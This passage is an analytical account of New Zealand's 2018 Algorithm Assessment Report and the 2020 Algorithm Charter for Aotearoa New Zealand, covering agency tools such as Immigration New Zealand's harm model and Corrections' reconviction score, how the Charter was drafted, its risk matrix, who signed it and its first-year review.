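# New Zealand's 2018 Algorithm Assessment Report and the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand

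## The 2018 review of how agencies used algorithms

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018) reviewed how 14 New Zealand government agencies used algorithms in decisions about people. The review led to the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand (Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country), a set of voluntary commitments on algorithm use that agencies have been able to sign since July 2020. When announcing the Charter, the New Zealand Government cited the 2018 finding that agencies needed greater consistency to use algorithms safely and effectively.

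The Government Chief Data Steward and the Government Chief Digital Officer led the review. The Chief Data Steward leads on government data and is also the head of Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. The Chief Digital Officer leads on digital technology and in 2018 was also the head of the Department of Internal Affairs, which issues passports and registers births.

Both documents also bear on the government's relationship with Māori, which is guided by the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi (Te Tiriti o Waitangi), the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Māori data sovereignty is the position that Māori should hold authority over data from or about Māori people, language, culture and resources. *Review of the Statistics Act* (2018), a submission by the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, links the idea to the United Nations Declaration on the Rights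 of Indigenous Peoples. The 2018 review urged agencies to work a te ao Māori (Māori world view) perspective into algorithms through partnership, and to treat data about Māori as taonga (a treasured thing), but it did not propose giving Māori authority over the data.

### Why ministers ordered a stocktake

By early 2018, tools at three agencies had caused public concern. The Ministry of Social Development, which runs the benefit system, had proposed a study to help build a tool for predicting which children were at risk of abuse. *Where did it algo wrong*, an April 2018 commentary by Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli, dates that controversy to three years earlier. In September 2017 attention turned to the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, which was using past claims to predict which clients would need help and for how long. A lawyer specialising in ACC cases told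 the public broadcaster, RNZ (2017), that people with the same injury might get very different treatment because of their risk scores. University of Otago researchers warned in another RNZ report (2017) that the tool might discriminate unfairly against some clients.

Immigration New Zealand's pilot of a "harm model" became public a few weeks before the stocktake. On 5 April 2018, RNZ's *Immigration NZ using data system to predict likely troublemakers* reported that the agency had spent 18 months modelling the age, gender and ethnicity of people who had overstayed their visas. It wanted to identify which groups tended to run up hospital debts or commit crimes so that it could deport similar people sooner. The Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, learned of the pilot from RNZ that morning. The next day, the agency confirmed that it had already used the pilot to deport people, according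 to RNZ's *Confirmation overstayers deported using profiling programme* (2018).

Lees-Galloway suspended the work on 9 April. In RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018), the minister denied that officials had used race or nationality and called the tool a spreadsheet for ranking people, not a predictive model. Few specialists were reassured. StatsChat's *Posts from April 2018* (2018) criticised the tool for using a points total with so little fitting to data. Knott and colleagues pointed out that many algorithms run in Excel, and asked which algorithm this was and what its margin of error might be.

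Documents released that July complicated the denial. RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018) reports that one pilot had targeted Indian students, and that a regional team's points matrix for ranking cases scored whether the suspect was Indian. The agency had already scrapped the work by then. It cited the Privacy Commissioner's view that the analytical tool had not been used for racial profiling.

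How far this affair led to the stocktake can only be inferred. Four ministers met on 7 May to discuss the growing use of algorithms in government decisions. A week later, Stats NZ's briefing *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018) proposed a review because nobody held a central record of the tools or the decisions they supported. Neither the released text of that briefing nor the public announcement of 23 May, New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018), mentions the harm model. In the announcement, ministers used organ donation and road safety as examples instead. But the timing suggests a link, and the Ministry of Social Development told the review that media attention to algorithms had risen sharply over the previous 6 to 12 months, often with talk of "machines making decisions".

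### The six principles

Officials already had a yardstick to hand. Stats NZ and the Privacy Commissioner, the independent privacy regulator, had been looking at how agencies used predictive risk modelling. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Data Analytics Forum Panel presentation* (2018), they wanted guidance that would help agencies avoid poorly built models that compounded bad outcomes. The result was a single page, Stats NZ and the Privacy Commissioner's *Principles for the safe and effective use of data and analytics* (2018), published in May:

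- Deliver clear public benefit. Agencies must be able to demonstrate the benefit, and the principle includes considering stakeholders' views, checking for bias and embedding a te ao Māori perspective.
- Ensure data is fit for purpose, with special care over data that someone first collected for another reason.
- Focus on people, including their privacy and the risk that combined datasets will re-identify them.
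- Maintain transparency about what data agencies hold and how they reach decisions, in plain language.
- Understand the limitations of any analysis, and check regularly for bias.
- Retain human oversight, so that significant decisions involve human judgement.

### What agencies answered

In June and July 2018 the 14 agencies filled in a standard form. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Agency Submissions* (2018) reproduces the questions and replies. Agencies described their data, their algorithms, who built them and what safeguards applied. They also had to say whether anyone had challenged a decision and whether they expected to use artificial intelligence (AI).

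The form divided algorithms into three categories. An operational algorithm is an analytical process that makes, or materially informs, decisions with a significant effect on individuals or groups. Algorithms for policy development and research are used to forecast demand or test possible interventions, without a direct or significant effect on anyone. A business rule is a simple rule, written by people, that decides or limits something with little discretion, such as an eligibility threshold. Agencies were asked for a full account only of their operational algorithms, and for examples of their business rules.

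Agencies assessed themselves for the review, according to the Stats NZ web page about it, and officials did no auditing. The report's appendix has 33 entries from 11 agencies. Comparing it with the submissions shows how much the list depended on how systems were classified and which ones were included. ACC classed its planned system for automatically approving simple claims as business rules, but the appendix lists it as an operational algorithm. The Department of Internal Affairs described three risk-scoring tools for regulating gambling and money laundering, but the appendix omits them. Immigration New Zealand has four entries, including a visa triage tool that sets how closely officers check an application, but the harm model is not among them.

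### The school-leaver tool

The Ministry of Social Development uses its tool in Youth Service NEET, a programme for young people not in employment, education or training. It began in 2012. The model uses a school leaver's age, address and school record (including truancy and the reason for leaving), whether the parents received a benefit, and whether anyone had ever notified Oranga Tamariki, the child protection ministry, about the young person.

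It uses these to rank school leavers by their risk of long-term unemployment. The top 10% are rated "high", the next 10% "medium", the next 20% "low" and the remaining 60% "very low". The ministry passes the top 40% to community organisations, which contact them and offer help. The rating also determines how much funding the organisation receives. Staff at the organisation then make their own assessment. If it differs from the model's rating, they can ask the ministry to change the rating, and the ministry told the review that it usually does. Information from the organisations goes back into the model.

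The Stats NZ report gives no accuracy figure for any of this. The Ministry of Social Development's *The effectiveness of the Youth Service NEET programme* (2025) gives one for a version revised in 2020, which predicted whether someone would spend more than three months on a main benefit before turning 19. It scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random young person who spent that long on a benefit and one who did not, the model rates the first as higher risk about 79% of the time. That is useful for sorting a large group, but the model can easily be wrong about any one person. Before that revision, Youth Service providers complained in the Ministry's *NEET trial report* (2019) that the ratings did not match their own view of the young people they met.

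### The reconviction tool

The Department of Corrections named one operational algorithm, the Risk of Reconviction/Risk of Re-imprisonment tool (RoC*RoI). The department's psychologists built it in 1995 with statisticians at the University of Canterbury. It estimates the probability that an offender will be convicted and imprisoned for new offending within five years.

The calculation uses about 30 variables, drawn automatically from the department's database. They include age, sex, age at first offence, the number and frequency of convictions, past prison terms and the length of the most recent period out of prison. Several variables measure the seriousness of offences, based on the average sentence, in days, that courts impose for each type of offence. One of these gives recent offences more weight. Scores range from 0 to 0.9999. A score below 0.3 counts as low risk, 0.3 to just under 0.7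 as medium, and 0.7 or more as high.

The score is one factor in deciding how intensively to supervise someone on a community sentence, who can enter rehabilitation programmes, how secure a prisoner's conditions should be, and whether to grant parole. Staff can override it when they have information the formula leaves out. The Parole Board expects prisoners with high scores to complete an intensive rehabilitation programme. Offenders have challenged scores in court, but the department said no judge had criticised the method.

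Ethnicity is not a variable, as Stats NZ reported, but it used to be. Tom Hemopo, on behalf of the iwi (tribe) Ngāti Kahungunu, took a claim against the tool to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005) summary relates that the department neutralised the ethnicity variable between the filing of the claim and the hearing in December 2004. The Tribunal found no evidence that the tool caused prejudice to Māori. (Corrections told the 2018 review that the Tribunal had faulted it for not consulting Māori on RoC*RoI; the Tribunal's summary attaches that criticism to a companion tool for assessing Māori offenders' cultural needs.)

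A formula built on criminal records will reflect ethnic disparities in imprisonment whether or not it includes ethnicity. The Department of Corrections' *Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* reported that, after recalibration, ethnicity could be dropped from its tool with no measurable loss of accuracy. The remaining variables, mostly criminal history, therefore already carried whatever predictive information ethnicity had added. The Waitangi Tribunal later reported that Māori made up half of New Zealand's prisoners but 15% of its population. The 2018 report does not examine whether the tool's errors fell more heavily on one group.

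### Findings

Three-quarters of the agencies described their operational algorithms online, in formats ranging from technical papers to infographics. Stats NZ found that readers often had to know fairly precisely what they were looking for to find these descriptions. Ten of the 14 agencies combined in-house and outside expertise to develop algorithms, two relied on their own staff, one relied on outside experts, and one used no operational algorithms. Eight expected to build algorithms that relied on AI, five did not and one was unsure.

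Safeguards were stronger during a tool's development than later. Every agency with operational algorithms had some form of assurance during development, such as a privacy assessment or peer review. Only a minority described a formal process for considering a tool's limitations, and few reviewed existing algorithms regularly. Half said they would consider setting up or expanding groups to oversee their models. None of the material mentioned seeking the views of the people the algorithms were about, although officials acknowledged that this might have happened during wider policy work.

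No agency described making a significant decision that went against someone, or affected their freedom or entitlements, without a human involved. But the report names two automated processes that could have such effects. Inland Revenue could automatically take money through a person's bank or employer to meet debts such as child support, after giving the person a chance to settle. A bill then before Parliament would let court systems order deductions for unpaid fines without an officer making the decision. Officials treated these processes as different because legislation openly authorised them and people could ask for a review. Those are reasonable grounds for defending the processes, but the decisions are still automated.

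The review's categories also made this result look better than it was. The Ministry of Social Development said that many benefit decisions follow rules built into its computer systems, and that case managers have no discretion over some of these rules, such as the income limit for receiving a benefit. These are business rules, and the review included only a small sample of them.

### Recommendations

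The recommendations fall into five groups, mostly phrased as things to which agencies should give consideration:

1. Human oversight: formal policies on the balance between automated and human decisions.
2. Development and procurement: ways to hear from the people affected, to embed a te ao Māori perspective, and to weigh privacy, ethics and human rights.
3. Information and transparency: clear explanations of how algorithms inform significant decisions, with technical detail, including computer code, for those who want it.
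4. Review and safeguard: regular formal checks on algorithms that inform significant decisions.
5. Sharing best practice: a possible centre of excellence, and access to outside experts in privacy, ethics and data.

Almost all the agencies wanted more guidance from the centre. Corrections was an exception, and saw no need for guidance or for outside expertise.

### The claim of public benefit

The executive summary of the Stats NZ report states that all the algorithms belong to policies that "deliver clear public benefit". The body of the report makes a weaker claim, that the policies "are intended to deliver some level of public benefit". A later conference paper on the review by Vince (2019) uses the weaker claim, which is the one the evidence supports. The May principles required agencies to demonstrate benefit, but agencies mostly supplied their own accounts of it.

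The Ministry of Education said its school bus software saved $20 million a year and cut the time needed to review a route from up to four weeks to four hours. ACC reported that client satisfaction had risen from 68% to 78% since it began using its claims prediction tool, but said it did not try to isolate the effect of its algorithms.

The school-leaver programme's effects can be tested properly because researchers have compared participants with similar young people who did not take part. The 2018 report says the programme worked best for those with a high risk rating, who did better in education and spent less time on a benefit than non-participants. An earlier study for the Treasury, Dixon and Crichton's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Youth Service* (2016), found a modest gain in sustained study, no gain in employment and slightly more benefit receipt, according to the summary in VOCEDplus'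 *Focus on Outcomes of youth employability initiatives*.

The Ministry of Social Development reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 evaluation, using data from a longer period. Over two years, people who started the service between 2017 and 2020 spent about three weeks less in education, employment or training than their matched counterparts and nearly three weeks more on income support, although their qualifications were slightly higher after one year. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the groups, and some of the comparison group probably had help from elsewhere. Results were worse for people with low and very low ratings, so the 2018 claim about the high-risk group may be more accurate than the average suggests. Still, a tool can rank people well and refer them to a service that does them little good, and the 2018 review had no way to detect this.

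### Responses

University of Otago researchers welcomed the report in *Stock-take of AI in government a great start* but pointed out what it lacked. James Maclaurin remarked that a list is very different from an audit, and found almost nothing in the report on how accurate the algorithms were, what kinds of error they made, or whether those errors differed between groups. John Zerilli asked whether human oversight meant in practice vetting a design, monitoring its use, or checking each decision. Zerilli also warned that people who come to depend on a system's recommendations may offer only false reassurance. The group noted that the report dealt with explaining how systems work in general, whereas someone appealing a decision needs to know how the system reached that decision.

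Knott and colleagues had already made these demands in April, before ministers ordered the stocktake. They proposed an agency that would publish a complete list of the government's predictive tools, with each tool's accuracy and any sign of bias. The report included only a partial list and suggested a centre of excellence with an advisory role.

Frith Tweedie, a digital law specialist at the consultancy EY, wrote in CIO New Zealand that the report's "perky approach" risked playing down the dangers and that its recommendations lacked detail. Tweedie pointed out that it recommended nothing on data quality, despite warning that poor data ruins an algorithm. Nor did it suggest how agencies could be open about tools whose suppliers claim commercial secrecy, a problem officials had raised in the report.

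Ministers discussed the report on 31 October 2018 and, according to a later Stats NZ briefing, agreed that the two lead officials should draw up a proposal for Cabinet in response.

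## How the Charter was drafted and what it says, 2019 to July 2020

### Four options for ministers

By June 2019 officials had four possible responses to the 2018 recommendations. Agencies could keep acting independently. Ministers could order them to carry out a list of specific actions. Agencies could sign a voluntary charter. Or the government could start a long-term programme of ethics training and professional development for its data analysts. Stats NZ recommended the charter and the training together.

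Officials had scored each option out of 12, giving the mandatory plan 10 and the charter 8. They passed over the mandatory plan anyway because agencies had "limited appetite" for it. The scores are weaker evidence for the mandatory plan than the totals suggest, because one of the four criteria was cost and officials appear to have given more expensive options more points on it. Without that criterion, both options score 7.

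Officials also ruled out an independent regulator for the time being. University of Otago researchers had called for regulation in a report that May, summarised in the New Zealand Law Society's *Regulation of government AI algorithms needed, says report*. Stats NZ supported a regulator in principle but wanted more experience and evidence first. Ministers endorsed the charter and the training, and agreed that the work could eventually lead to regulation.

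The Algorithm Charter was modelled on the Accessibility Charter, a pledge to make government information accessible that 37 chief executives had signed by January 2019. Signatories to the Accessibility Charter reported on their progress every six months, and the reports went to a minister. The Algorithm Charter also had signatories, but it did not adopt this reporting system.

### From the first draft to public consultation

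Officials sent a draft to 28 agencies, and 17 replied in writing. According to Stats NZ's September 2019 briefing, *Developing the Charter*, some were ready to sign. Others supported the draft's purpose but had concerns about its scope and about how they would be held to it. Still others would not sign the draft as it stood, or thought signing was inappropriate because they used no algorithms. Much of the feedback was that a charter was "too little", though other agencies had called the mandatory plan "too much".

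The revised draft contained ten commitments for agencies to meet over five years. Officials softened it before publishing it for consultation in October as Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter* (2019). They replaced the September requirement that agencies "ensure" they took account of communities such as disabled people and Pasifika (people of Pacific Islands heritage) with one to do so "as appropriate". They also narrowed the draft's scope from algorithms in general to operational algorithms.

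The consultation ran from 17 October to 31 December 2019 and drew 34 submissions, 12 from individuals. Stats NZ's *Consultation and submissions summary* reports that 68% considered a charter an important step forward, while 14 submissions called for more than the draft offered. Ten proposed a body to advise or oversee agencies. The University of Otago wanted a regulator that would keep a register of government algorithms and report on them every year. InternetNZ, which administers the .nz domain, thought the charter should be compulsory for agencies with operational algorithms. The University of Auckland suggested an algorithm impact assessment, in which an agency answers a structured set of questions about an algorithm's purpose, risks and safeguards before using it.

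Nine submitters wanted the charter to cover more than operational algorithms, while three supported keeping it to those. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties (NZCCL, 2019) also distrusted the evidence officials were using. It complained that the 2018 report implied that the police had no facial recognition system, when they were then deploying their second.

### What Te Mana Raraunga asked for

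Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, rejected the idea of a voluntary charter. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* cites the history of the state's handling of Māori data and the evidence that algorithms can entrench inequities. The network wanted regulation that included accountability, redress and Māori data governance at all levels. It wanted Māori to help decide which data went into algorithms and to control the rules for using Māori data. It also wanted agencies to report regularly on how their algorithms affected Māori, and to treat free, prior and informed consent as the preferred basis for collecting and using data.

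The network also argued that transparency was the wrong test, because an agency can explain exactly what it did without showing that its actions were ethical or acceptable to the people concerned. It was also unclear what "embed a Te Ao Māori perspective" meant or how anyone would monitor it.

Officials accepted some of the network's requests. They added a reference to the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, strengthened the wording on consultation and required agencies to provide a channel for challenging decisions. They did not add recognition of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the network had also requested, or any governing role for Māori. The final text sets Māori data sovereignty aside as a complex matter that needs "separate consideration". Stats NZ's February 2020 briefing, *Developing the Charter*, explains that officials were working on governance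 arrangements with the Data Iwi Leaders, who represent iwi on data. That was a reason to leave the design to a joint process, but the Charter gives no date or outcome for that process.

### The dispute over scope

Officials at first sided with the public, proposing on 13 February 2020 that the Charter cover all of an agency's new algorithms from the day it signed and all its existing ones after five years. Stats NZ also suggested publishing a quarterly list of signatories' new algorithms.

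Two weeks later they had to tell the minister that some agencies, including heavy users of data, would refuse to sign. According to Stats NZ's 27 February aide-memoire, *Developing the Charter* (2020), a charter limited to operational algorithms would cover one to six algorithms per agency. Nobody knew how many a wider charter would cover. The agencies expected high compliance costs and delays to their analytical work. They also argued that a wide scope could make it harder for the public to tell which algorithms mattered most.

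Ministers received four options:

- all new algorithms, with existing ones to follow over five years
- the same, but without business rules
- operational algorithms only
- operational algorithms for two years, then everything except business rules.

Agencies broadly supported the last of these. But after a delay for the COVID-19 lockdown, officials settled on a different compromise, a risk matrix. Each agency would rate its own algorithms, and the rating would determine whether the commitments applied, as Stats NZ's *Report to the Minister of Statistics* (2020) explained on 9 July.

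A few agencies still wanted detailed definitions of the terms in the matrix. Officials replied that the Charter was a public commitment, not a technical document, and promised guidance with worked examples. Officials also expected civil society groups to object to self-assessment. Their answer was that agencies had the public's best interests in mind and knew the subject best. The point about knowledge is fair, but good intentions are a weak answer to the objection, because an agency that wants to use a tool has a reason to rate its risk low.

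The public side gave up more in the compromise than the agencies did. The Charter has neither the five-year deadline nor the quarterly list. In return, it does not exclude any type of algorithm. Drafts attached to Stats NZ's *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020) had said that the Charter could not fully address artificial intelligence, but the final text omits that reservation. It also does not define "algorithm", on the ground that a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one. On that reasoning, it would not matter whether Immigration New Zealand's harm model was a predictive model or, as the minister had insisted in 2018, a spreadsheet.

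### The six commitments

The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) requires each agency that signs it to assess the impact of decisions that its algorithms inform, whatever the risk rating. The six commitments then apply according to that rating.

The first is transparency, which means explaining clearly how algorithms inform decisions. In 2018 most agencies had descriptions of their algorithms online, but readers struggled to find them. Under the Charter, an explanation "may include" plain-English documentation, information about data and processes, and information about how the agency collects, secures and stores data. These measures are optional, whereas the October draft firmly committed agencies to publishing how they collect and store data and to offering technical information on request. The Charter is stricter than the draft about withholding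 explanations. Under the draft, agencies could do so for "reasons of greater public good", while the Charter mentions only lawful restrictions.

Under the partnership commitment, agencies embed a te ao Māori perspective when they develop and use algorithms, in keeping with Treaty principles. This follows a recommendation of the 2018 review, but the Charter does not define what embedding involves. Partnership is the only one of the six commitments to mention public benefit, which agencies are to deliver "through Treaty commitments". Unlike the May 2018 principles, the Charter does not call for agencies to be able to demonstrate that benefit.

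The people commitment responds to a gap in the 2018 material, which did not mention seeking the views of the people the algorithms were about. Signatories commit to identifying and actively engaging with people and groups who have an interest in algorithms, and to consulting those the algorithms affect. The October draft had required consultation only with groups interested in an algorithm's development. Consultation still falls short of what Te Mana Raraunga wanted, which was for communities to share in decisions.

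Signatories commit to understanding the limitations of their data and to identifying and managing bias. In 2018, only a minority of agencies described a formal process for considering data limitations. The Charter sets no test for bias and does not mention accuracy, so an agency could keep this commitment without publishing the error rates that James Maclaurin had looked for in the 2018 report.

To safeguard privacy, ethics and human rights, signatories commit to regularly peer reviewing their algorithms for unintended consequences and acting on the results. Few agencies had been reviewing existing algorithms regularly, and this is probably the commitment most likely to catch a faulty tool. However, the Charter doesn't specify who should do the reviews or how often, and it doesn't require agencies to publish them, so an unpublished check by a colleague would be enough. The October draft also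 covered procurement, but the Charter refers only to development and use, although most agencies in the 2018 review relied partly on outside expertise to develop their algorithms.

Under human oversight, the Charter requires agencies to name a contact for public inquiries, provide a channel for challenging or appealing decisions, and explain the role of humans in them. In 2018, the only significant adverse decisions that agencies described as made without human involvement were automated deductions for debts and fines. But none of the Charter's three duties requires human involvement in decisions, so an agency could automate a decision completely, explain that no human had a role, and still meet all three. The October draft, by contrast, had referred to appeal "via a human".

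### How the risk matrix works

The matrix sets the likelihood of an unintended adverse outcome against its impact. Each has three levels:

- Likelihood is *probable* if the outcome will probably occur often in standard operations, *occasional* if it will probably occur at some time, and *improbable* if it is unlikely but possible.
- Impact is *low* if the effect of the decisions is isolated "and/or" not serious, *moderate* if it reaches a moderate number of people and/or is moderately severe, and *high* if it is widespread and/or serious.

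An agency *could* apply the Charter if the combined rating is low, *should* if it is moderate, and *must* if it is high. Bushell-Embling (2020) reported in *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter* that algorithms ranking highly on both scales fall into the last group. The rating is meant to let agencies start with high-risk decisions and leave out most business rules, though a business rule with serious effects could still come within the Charter.

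The Charter is intended to focus on uses with a "high or critical risk", but its risk scale has no critical rating. The word "critical" may be left over from another scale. The mismatch makes little practical difference, because a high rating already makes the commitments compulsory for a signatory.

Another late change could matter more. In the version officials sent to the minister on 9 July, agencies were to rate the likelihood of "an adverse outcome". The published version says "an unintended adverse outcome". Many important government decisions harm someone on purpose, such as refusing a visa or taking money to repay a debt. On a strict reading, a tool that supports such decisions exactly as intended would score low on likelihood. But the Charter also says it is appropriate to apply it wherever algorithms can significantly affect people's wellbeing, and an agency that relied on the strict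 reading would be ignoring that sentence.

### An illustration: visa triage

Immigration New Zealand's triage tool shows how much depends on the assessor. The ratings below are an illustration, not the agency's own.

The tool sorts tourists, students and migrants into high, medium or low risk. The category affects how closely an application is checked by an officer, who makes the decision. In RNZ's *'Like swimming in crocodile waters'*, an immigration manager says staff identify patterns, such as the overstaying rates of certain nationalities or visa types, and feed them into the system. Immigration New Zealand does not publish the risk factors. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which runs the agency, has denied in a reply to an information request that triage uses algorithms to identify "high risk countries" (MBIE, 2023). Both accounts could be true if staff find the patterns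 and the software only applies them.

RNZ (2025) reported that roughly 160,000 paper applications a year made up about 15% of the visa workload, which implies just over a million applications a year in total.

Suppose one assessor treats a wrongful refusal as the relevant harm. An officer decides every case, so the assessor judges it improbable that the tool will cause one. The tool's direct effect is a closer check, which isn't serious, so the assessor rates the impact as low. These ratings put the tool in the lowest-risk corner of the grid, where the agency could apply the Charter but doesn't have to.

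A second assessor counts delay and extra suspicion as harms too. Any such system will flag some genuine applicants, and wrongly flagging only 1% of a million applicants a year would affect 10,000 people. This assessor therefore rates the harm as probable and its impact as widespread, which puts the tool in the highest risk category, where the agency must apply the Charter.

Both assessors' readings are consistent with the text, because the "and/or" in the definitions means that a mild but widespread effect fits both low impact and high impact. But the first assessor's trust in the officer is open to doubt. Colin Gavaghan, a law professor at the University of Otago, told RNZ (2022) that people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when the decision is theirs.

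In practice, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) does not have to use the Charter's risk matrix. Its algorithm policy covers tools that rate medium or higher under its own risk framework.

### Who signed

The Charter had 21 signatories when it was launched in late July 2020. The official list in Stats NZ's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, as stored in June 2026, has 29. Nine agencies had joined, and the Pike River Recovery Agency was no longer listed.

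| Kind of agency | Signed at launch | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, children and health | Social Development; Oranga Tamariki; ACC; Social Wellbeing Agency | Health; Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission; Institute for Public Health and Forensic Science |
| Justice and defence | Corrections; Justice; Defence Force | Police |
| Tax, data and administration | Inland Revenue; Stats NZ; Internal Affairs | Public Service Commission |
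| Education | Education | Tertiary Education Commission; Education Review Office |
| Māori and population groups | Māori Development; Te Arawhiti (Māori–Crown relations); Pacific Peoples; Women | |
| Land, housing, transport and environment | Land Information; Housing and Urban Development; Transport; Transport Agency; Environment; Pike River Recovery Agency | |
| Business, immigration and foreign affairs | | Business, Innovation and Employment; Foreign Affairs and Trade |

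Ten of the 14 agencies in the 2018 review signed the Charter at launch. The police, the Ministry of Health, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, and the Customs Service did not, so the Charter did not at first cover visa triage or any police system. Of those four, only Customs had still not signed by 2026. The intelligence agencies have not signed either. Nor has Health New Zealand, although *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, an appendix it published under its Māori name, Te Whatu Ora, explains how the ratings work.

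The Charter had 27 signatories by December 2021, according to Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), written by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The reviewers interviewed an unnamed organisation that made sophisticated use of algorithms but had not signed because it doubted it had the resources to comply. They thought it might have overestimated the work required.

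Signing is voluntary, and the Charter has no sanctions for agencies that break their commitments and no formal monitoring to detect breaches. Officials had defended this in February 2020 by pointing out that chief executives already answered to the State Services Commissioner, and that people could complain to the Ombudsman or the Privacy Commissioner. Those routes depend on someone knowing that an algorithm contributed to a decision. The only check the Charter provided for was a review after 12 months.

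### Reactions at launch

In the press release *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, said that no other government had set out standards to guide public agencies' use of algorithms. That was an exaggeration, since the 2019 options briefing had described France as having legislated for algorithmic transparency. In a later blog post, *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, johnielb defends Shaw's description of the Charter as a world first but acknowledges that Canada already had comparable provisions.

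Gavaghan, one of the researchers who had called for regulation in 2019, found "plenty to like" in the Charter and thought other governments could use it as a blueprint. But Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards* (2020) reported that Gavaghan said the test would be implementation, and still wanted an oversight body with authority across government. The article also noted that the Charter had no enforcement mechanism and that the police, whom privacy advocates had criticised the year before for introducing facial recognition without announcing it, had not signed. A spokesman for Shaw replied that no agency had ruled out signing and that more were likely to do so.

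## The first year and the independent review of 2021

### How the reviewers worked

Stats NZ hired Taylor Fry to carry out the Charter's 12-month review, called the Year 1 Review. Two consultants held hour-long interviews with ten outside experts and with officials at the 14 agencies they thought most likely to have high-risk algorithms. They also sent short online questionnaires to senior analytics officials, to 12 signatories that made little or no use of algorithms, and to 18 agencies that had not signed. They read agencies' internal policies and compared the Charter with similar frameworks in Australia, Britain and Canada.

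Stats NZ excluded four subjects from the review: changes to the Charter's text, its voluntary nature, its extension to the private sector, and its outcomes and value for money. It considered the Charter too new for anyone to judge its outcomes. The review can therefore show what agencies said they had done, but not whether the Charter made any decision fairer or more accurate. The reviewers tested no algorithms and mostly reported what "some", "many" or "most" agencies told them, without giving numbers.

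### What agencies had done

The reviewers called progress reasonable for the time available. Many signatories had listed their algorithms and rated the risks, but few had applied specific commitments to specific algorithms. Some were only starting their lists or had listed only a few examples, although 14 agencies had already done a similar exercise for the 2018 review.

Several agencies had set up ethics committees or hired staff to carry out the commitments. The Ministry of Social Development had written a guide for its data scientists on applying ethical principles to particular methods. Some agencies were asking suppliers harder questions about how their models reached results and how biased those models were. Others had chosen a simpler model over a more accurate one because people could oversee it more easily. These choices are one of the few signs that the Charter affected how agencies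 built algorithms, though a less accurate model will usually make more mistakes about people.

The reviewers give little evidence about public consultation. They report in one sentence that some agencies had engaged with people whom algorithms might affect, and they give no examples.

Transparency produced more visible results. The reviewers singled out the Ministry of Justice's *The Algorithm Charter*, a web page listing three algorithms that help the ministry collect fines and other debts. None uses machine learning:

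- The Task Generator gives cases points and uses them to decide which tasks go to officers and bailiffs first.
- Another algorithm lists, each day, the debtors from whose wages or benefits the ministry could take money. Officers check the list before issuing orders.
- The third looks for debtors' current contact details by matching records with the Ministry of Social Development, Inland Revenue and a credit reporting agency. A match can automatically trigger a letter.

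The ministry explains each algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, who uses the results and how the ministry rated it on the Charter's risk matrix. This is far easier to follow than the scattered descriptions that Stats NZ found in 2018. But the ministry's page has no heading for error rates, which matter for a system that could send a debt letter to the wrong address. The ministry also describes its commitment as covering "operational algorithms", the narrower scope that officials had dropped from the Charter before launch.

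The Charter's contribution to this progress is often unclear. Agencies were already using overlapping frameworks, such as a privacy, human rights and ethics assessment, and some had incorporated the Charter's commitments into them. The reviewers therefore said only that the Charter had at least partly influenced the changes made by most signatories. They were more confident about the online lists of algorithms, and thought most of these would not exist without the Charter.

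Stats NZ was less cautious in a July 2022 briefing to its minister, in which it attributed the new risk policies, ethics committees and stocktakes outright to the Charter. It released the briefing with its *Official Information Act request* (2022).

### The police stocktake

The police signed the Charter later in 2020 and then hired Taylor Fry to take stock of their algorithms. According to RNZ's *Police using algorithms a huge problem for biases researcher says*, they wanted to make sure they were not breaching the Charter. Taylor Fry found about two dozen algorithms and assessed the ten riskiest.

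One of the ten, still in development, predicted how likely a motorist was to get into serious trouble on the road in the next three years. Officers would have used it at roadside stops to decide how to deal with a driver. Taylor Fry and a new expert panel led by Colin Gavaghan both raised concerns about it. The panel's duties included advising on algorithms in line with the Charter, according to New Zealand Police (2021). Gavaghan feared that the tool would carry historic biases into future policing. The police announced in July 2021 that they had stopped work on it (New Zealand Police, *Technology list and panel advice show Police technology policies are working*, 2021).

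This is the clearest case from the first year in which scrutiny linked to the Charter helped stop an algorithm. The police had also adopted their own policy on new technology, so the outcome cannot be credited to the Charter alone.

The stocktake also showed that the police had neglected older tools. RNZ's *Police drop technology designed to predict motorists* (2021) reported that since 2017 they had used an algorithm to help list the five highest-risk offenders each day, nationally and in each district, but had not properly updated it. They had used another algorithm to screen young offenders since 2009 and had not assessed its accuracy since 2016. Mark Evans, a police deputy chief executive, told RNZ that nothing in the advice suggested the algorithms had led to disproportionate outcomes, but without a recent accuracy check on the youth tool, the police were poorly placed to know.

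Karaitiana Taiuru, a data expert, worried that the algorithms drew on data from biased policing. He suggested that the police should perhaps have waited to sign the charter until they had dealt with bias and consulted Māori properly. But the police said that signing had prompted them to look at their algorithms.

Gavaghan's panel questioned how Taylor Fry had decided on the stocktake's risk ratings. One algorithm rated low-risk helped to identify whether a common type of crime was solvable, and Gavaghan told RNZ that this might be riskier than it looked if it influenced whether police began an investigation. The panel also called the stocktake's lack of attention to te ao Māori a major shortcoming. The police accepted all the panel's advice and all but one of Taylor Fry's recommendations. In the Year 1 Review, Taylor Fry later presented the stocktake as an example of progress, so it was partly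 assessing its own work.

### What counts as an algorithm

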